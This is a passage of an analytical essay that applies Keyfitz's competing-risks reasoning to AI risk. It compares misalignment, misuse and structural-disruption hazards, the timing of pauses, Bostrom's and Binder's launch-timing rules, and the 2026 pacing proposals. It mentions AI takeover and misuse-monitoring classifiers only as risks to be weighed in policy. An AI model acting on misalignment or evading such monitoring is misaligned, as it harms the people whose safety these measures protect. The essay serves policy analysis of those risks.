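Demographers faced the same problem with cancer. Keyfitz (1977), in *What Difference Would It Make If Cancer Were Eradicated?*, pointed out that cancer caused nearly 18 percent of American deaths, but eradicating it would add only 2.265 years, or about 3 percent, to men's life expectancy at 1964 death rates.

Keyfitz named the puzzle after Conrad Taeuber, who had drawn attention to it. The gain from curing cancer depends on how long the people saved live before something else kills them. A cure would cut deaths by 18 percent for the first few months, but not in the long run, since everyone dies of something. The argument that it would therefore change nothing, because people would die of heart disease instead, is too strong. Ending tuberculosis lengthened life appreciably because its victims were often young.

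Without the misalignment hazard, a window in Example B that was still open in month 24 would last another 15.5 months on average. The other two hazards already total 3.6 percent a month by then and keep growing.

The value of removing one risk therefore depends on which other risks remain. Removing misuse adds 4 months to the median if misalignment is still present, but 14 months if misalignment has already been removed. Removing both adds 20 months, about twice the sum of the gains from removing each alone. Canudas-Romo helped to show a similar effect in the United States, where people lost more years of life to cancer in 2000 than in 1970, although death rates from cancer had fallen.

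### The value of a small cut

Total eradication is rarely on offer, so Keyfitz also worked out what a marginal improvement is worth. Suppose a policy cuts hazard i by a small fraction δ at every date. This multiplies the survival probability by e^(δ·Hi), or roughly 1 + δ·Hi, where Hi is that risk's cumulative hazard. The mean window therefore grows by about

δ · ∫ Hi · S dt

The integral equals the risk's share of first failures multiplied by the average time that a window would have lasted if that failure hadn't happened. For Example B:

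| Hazard | Share of first failures | Average further life of a window saved from it | Gain in mean window from a 1 percent cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 51.9% | 5.5 months | 0.9 days |
| Misuse | 29.6% | 11.1 months | 1.0 days |
| Structural disruption | 18.5% | 9.8 months | 0.6 days |

A small cut in the misuse hazard gains slightly more time than an equal cut in the misalignment hazard. Misalignment causes far more failures, but most of them come late, when the window would probably have closed soon anyway. The ranking reverses for large cuts. Halving either hazard adds a little under two months to the mean length of the window, but removing misalignment entirely adds 8.0 months, compared with 3.8 for misuse.

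The ranking also changes if the goal is to gain more research rather than more time. Cutting the misalignment risk by 1 percent then adds the equivalent of 0.70 months of research at the starting pace, compared with 0.42 for misuse and 0.26 for structural disruption, because it protects the most productive months.

Keyfitz suggests spending a given sum for medical research on the cause with the largest product of two numbers, its integral and the fraction of that cause the money would eliminate. The same rule applies directly to AI risks. In Example B, someone who counts months should prefer work on misuse unless the same money would cut misalignment by a fraction at least 1.14 times as large. Someone who counts research should prefer work on misalignment unless the money would cut misuse by a fraction at least 1.65 times as large. Nobody knows either fraction for AI, and I doubt anyone could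 estimate them to within a factor of 1.65.

Keyfitz's calculations assume that the causes of death are independent. People saved from cancer are probably frailer than average, so the true gains would be smaller, and Keyfitz treats the calculated gains as upper limits. More fundamentally, cancer and heart disease might both result from the ageing of cells, in which case curing one would achieve little and the right target would be ageing itself. Racing between developers may be a similar common cause of the AI hazards. In Example B, a policy that slowed the race and so cut all three hazards by 1 percent would add about 2.4 days to the safe period.

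### What a pause stops and what it doesn't

A pause in AI progress immediately stops the step hazard. The state hazard from models already in use continues, but it falls if safety research progresses during the pause.

If only the leading closed developers pause, open models will keep catching up, and misuse may keep growing unless defences improve faster. Structural disruption could grow too, because companies would keep replacing workers with existing systems, and a sudden halt might bankrupt firms that borrowed to build data centres.

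Suppose a 12-month pause begins in month 12 of Example B, all the hazards are state hazards, and safety research achieves nothing. With misalignment alone, the window has a 9 percent chance of closing during the pause. With all three hazards, the chance is 30 percent if they stay at their month-12 levels and 35 percent if misuse and structural disruption keep growing at their usual pace. Starting the pause in month 24 instead would raise the chance to 54 percent with misalignment alone and 70 percent with all three.

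These percentages are the risk incurred during the pause, which the research done in that time has to offset. They are not the net effect of pausing, since a world that didn't pause would face larger hazards in the same months.

Gan considers a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff in which safety research produces no knowledge. The pause still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the laboratory afterwards moves through the most dangerous levels of capability faster, and the takeoff ends only 5.2 months late. With a misuse hazard of 1 percent a month added, the pause would lower the total risk by only about 3 points.

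That result depends on the step hazard being proportional to speed. If moving twice as fast more than doubles the danger per month, the rush after a pause could make things worse. This is the usual worry about a compute overhang, a stock of computing power that builds up during a pause and allows very fast progress when the pause ends.

### Waiting for a safer launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Waiting may bring a better surgeon, but the patient may die first.

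In the simplest version, which leaves out timing, Bostrom supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 by keeping death rates at those of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

The more useful version lets the launch risk fall as safety work proceeds. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent of its value each year, the best wait is about eight months. If it starts at 50 percent and falls at the same rate, the best wait is 9.4 years. In both cases, the risk at launch is roughly 19 percent. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because little waiting is needed, and so does very slow progress, because waiting barely reduces the risk.

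Damon Binder published a simpler rule for when to stop waiting in 2021. Let r be the chance that a launch ends in disaster, λ the background hazard from everything else, and γ the rate at which safety work reduces r. Success requires surviving the wait and then surviving the launch, which has probability S · (1 − r). Another short wait lowers S at the rate λ and raises 1 − r at the proportional rate γ · r / (1 − r). Waiting stops being worthwhile when the two are equal, which happens at

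r = λ / (λ + γ)

With a background extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the rule gives a launch risk of about 1 percent. With Bostrom's background hazard of 2.5 percent a year, the ordinary death rate of people with 40 years left to live, it gives 19 percent. So most of the difference between a cautious answer and Bostrom's comes from what counts as the background hazard.

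The rule can also be applied with misuse and structural disruption as the background hazard. If safety research reduces the launch risk as fast as in Gan's fitted example, 8.3 percent a month, then a background hazard of 0.1 percent a month justifies waiting until the launch risk falls to 1 percent. A background hazard of 1 percent a month justifies launching once the launch risk falls to 10 percent, and a hazard of 3 percent a month justifies launching at 26 percent. These thresholds apply only if a successful launch would end the background hazard.

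### The case for pausing late

Bostrom recommends moving quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. He argues that safety researchers learn fastest once they have the actual system to study.

In one set of assumptions in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, safety work reduces the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months after AGI becomes available, 25 percent a year for the next year, and 5 percent or less after that. The best pause is then very often 3.6 months or 1.3 years, the points where progress slows down. If the decision-maker can also choose how fast to reach AGI, the best choice in the model is often to get there sooner.

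This conflicts with Gan's result that delay does more harm than good late in the takeoff, mostly because Bostrom's main model assumes that an advanced system adds no danger until somebody launches it. In Gan's model, the laboratory is already running its most dangerous system during a late pause. Gan's assumption seems more realistic, since a developer would probably use such a system internally and spies might steal it. Very strict confinement would make Bostrom's assumption more reasonable.

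The other hazards also count against a long late pause. In month 24 of Example B, misuse and structural disruption together would have a 12 percent chance of closing the window during a 3.6-month pause and a 43 percent chance during a 1.3-year pause, even if neither hazard grew. Bostrom similarly warns that systems just short of AGI might spread biological weapons, disrupt politics or raise the stakes enough to cause a major war. In one scenario, doubling the background death rate shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.6 months if the initial risk is 20 percent, and from 6.3 years to 2.6 years if it is 80 percent.

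### Whose survival counts

Bostrom considers only people who are alive now and leaves future generations for other work. Critics think this choice decides too much of the result. The simplest model treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 97 percent of people. But the certain deaths would leave survivors who could have descendants, so anyone who cares even slightly about future people should think the 97 percent chance of extinction is worse. Bostrom answers that the models show what would increase life expectancy under their assumptions and do not by themselves support any policy.

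Another objection is that using the model repeatedly could delay launch forever. If the recommended wait is three years today, someone who reran the model next year for the people alive then might get three years again. This objection is weaker because a year of safety work lowers the launch risk, which shortens the recommended wait.

Ordinary deaths do not close the usable window, because alignment research continues when individual researchers grow old and die. Someone who wants the research finished should therefore leave these deaths, Bostrom's largest harm from delay, out of the calculation and count the misuse and structural hazards instead.

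### Other catastrophes during the delay

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) counts the risks to humanity as a whole. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research lowers this chance by about one percentage point. Nuclear war, climate change, natural pandemics and similar risks add only about 0.003 percent a year, based on estimates from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. On these figures, a year of delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

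The comparison is closer for dangerous new technologies. Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and other human-made risks combine to about 8 percent over the century, not far below his 10 percent for AI. A superintelligence that arrived first might protect people from these technologies. But McAleese notes that building it sooner would also leave less time for alignment. He prefers to slow the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones.

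Spread evenly, 8 percent a century is about 0.08 percent a year, so delay is still clearly worthwhile on McAleese's numbers, though it would do far more harm than good if the other hazards were 1 percent a month. By Binder's rule, if each year of waiting adds one point to a 50 percent chance of success, waiting is justified only while the background hazard is below 2 percent a year, or about 0.17 percent a month. McAleese also expects safety research to progress far more slowly than Gan does, which makes the case for delay much more sensitive to the other assumptions.

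### Whether speed can make the world safer

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that faster technological progress usually lowers the chance that humanity ever destroys itself. In its first model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology (a pure state hazard), so faster progress reduces the risk accumulated at each level by shortening the time spent there. If the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero, faster progress brings the safe period forward. Otherwise, a catastrophe is certain eventually, and faster progress cannot make it more likely.

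Their second argument is that safety is a luxury good. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they give up more consumption for safety. The hazard may therefore rise for a while and then decline.

The first model leaves out step hazards, and it applies only if everything relevant speeds up together. Suppose the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls over time as (1 + t)^(−2). If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2, and humanity has a 14 percent chance of surviving forever. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5 while the safety factor still falls as (1 + t)^(−2), the cumulative hazard is infinite, and the chance of surviving forever is zero.

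That second case looks a lot like the worry about AI, because human review, slow experiments and new laws don't speed up in proportion to AI progress. The argument for speed is much stronger if AI does most of the safety work and does it well.

### Gan's two paths with misuse added

In Gan's model, a takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk, while beginning with a year of safety research extends the path to 30 months and lowers the risk to 8 percent.

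The following extension, which is not in Gan's paper, adds a misuse hazard. This hazard is another invented input. Safety research doesn't reduce it, and it ends when the takeoff ends. At 1 percent a month, it adds 0.18 to the cumulative hazard of the fast path and 0.30 to that of the slow path.

| Misuse hazard | Total risk, 18-month path | Total risk, 30-month path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 8% |
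| 1% a month | 79% | 32% |
| 3% a month | 85% | 63% |
| 5% a month | 90% | 79% |
| 11% a month | 97% | 97% |

Delay still wins at 1 percent a month, but it now lowers the risk by 47 percentage points instead of 67. Almost all the remaining risk on the slow path comes from misuse. (The 75 percent assumes safety research at its fitted productivity, and the 8 percent assumes 0.69 times that. At the fitted productivity the slow path's risk is 2 percent without misuse and 27 percent with it. At the lower productivity, full speed would be even more dangerous than 75 percent.)

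The case for delay depends heavily on the 75 percent misalignment risk at full speed. Gan cites a range from surveys of AI researchers that tops out at 10 percent. If the risk were 10 percent and a year of research reduced its cumulative hazard in the same proportion, then at a misuse hazard of 1 percent a month, the total risk would be 25 percent on the fast path and 26 percent on the slow path, making delay slightly worse.

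The comparison also depends on whether finishing the takeoff would end misuse. If misuse continues at the same rate afterwards, the fast path faces it for those 12 months too, and its total risk by month 30 is 81 percent, compared with 32 percent for the slower path. The extra year then adds no misuse risk. Bostrom, Binder and McAleese all assume that a successful superintelligence would remove most other dangers, and much of their case against long delays depends on that assumption.

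### The dispute over pacing in late 2026

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model is allowed to help build its successors. He considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the waits but thinks they are too short. The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, estimates that they would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's own experiment with a 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about 2 and 4 weeks respectively if it lasted throughout the takeoff. Lifland would rather pause AI research and development as soon as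 possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the negotiations failed, Lifland thinks the United States should go as slowly as it could without losing to China.

Larsen and Dean, also of the AI Futures Project, offer a more detailed plan in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). Companies would use no more than 15 percent of their computing power to improve capabilities. They would disclose how they use that power, and independent auditors would check the disclosures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent a takeover and want governments to use that time to set up something more durable.

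Others object to slowing down at all. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". His objection is about who would benefit from the rules, so estimates of the hazards could not settle it.

Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much safety research is needed. Lifland doesn't believe that anyone is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The other hazards, which barely matter during a delay of a few months, matter a great deal during one that long. If misuse and structural disruption had a 1 percent chance of ending the safe period each month, they would have a 5 percent chance of ending it within 5 months and a 45 percent chance within 5 years.

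One can work out the longest delay that could possibly lower the total risk, on the generous assumption that it would remove misalignment altogether. It is the cumulative hazard of misalignment divided by the monthly hazard from everything else:

| Misalignment risk without delay | Longest useful delay, other hazards 1% a month | Longest useful delay, other hazards 0.1% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 139 months | 116 years |
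| 25% | 29 months | 24 years |
| 10% | 11 months | 9 years |
| 5% | 5 months | 4 years |

Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's risk estimate of 75 percent can support a slowdown of several years in either column, but someone who puts the risk at 10 percent can support it only if the other hazards are small or the slowdown reduces them too.

A slowdown might well change the other risks. In an illustration by Larsen and Dean, the share of computing power used to improve capabilities falls from 64 to 19 percent, and the share used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. Customers would use existing models far more, which could increase misuse and speed up job losses while misalignment risk grew more slowly. The share used for classifiers that detect misuse rises from 4 to 11 percent, roughly in proportion to the customers' share, so monitoring would keep up with use but not become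 stricter.
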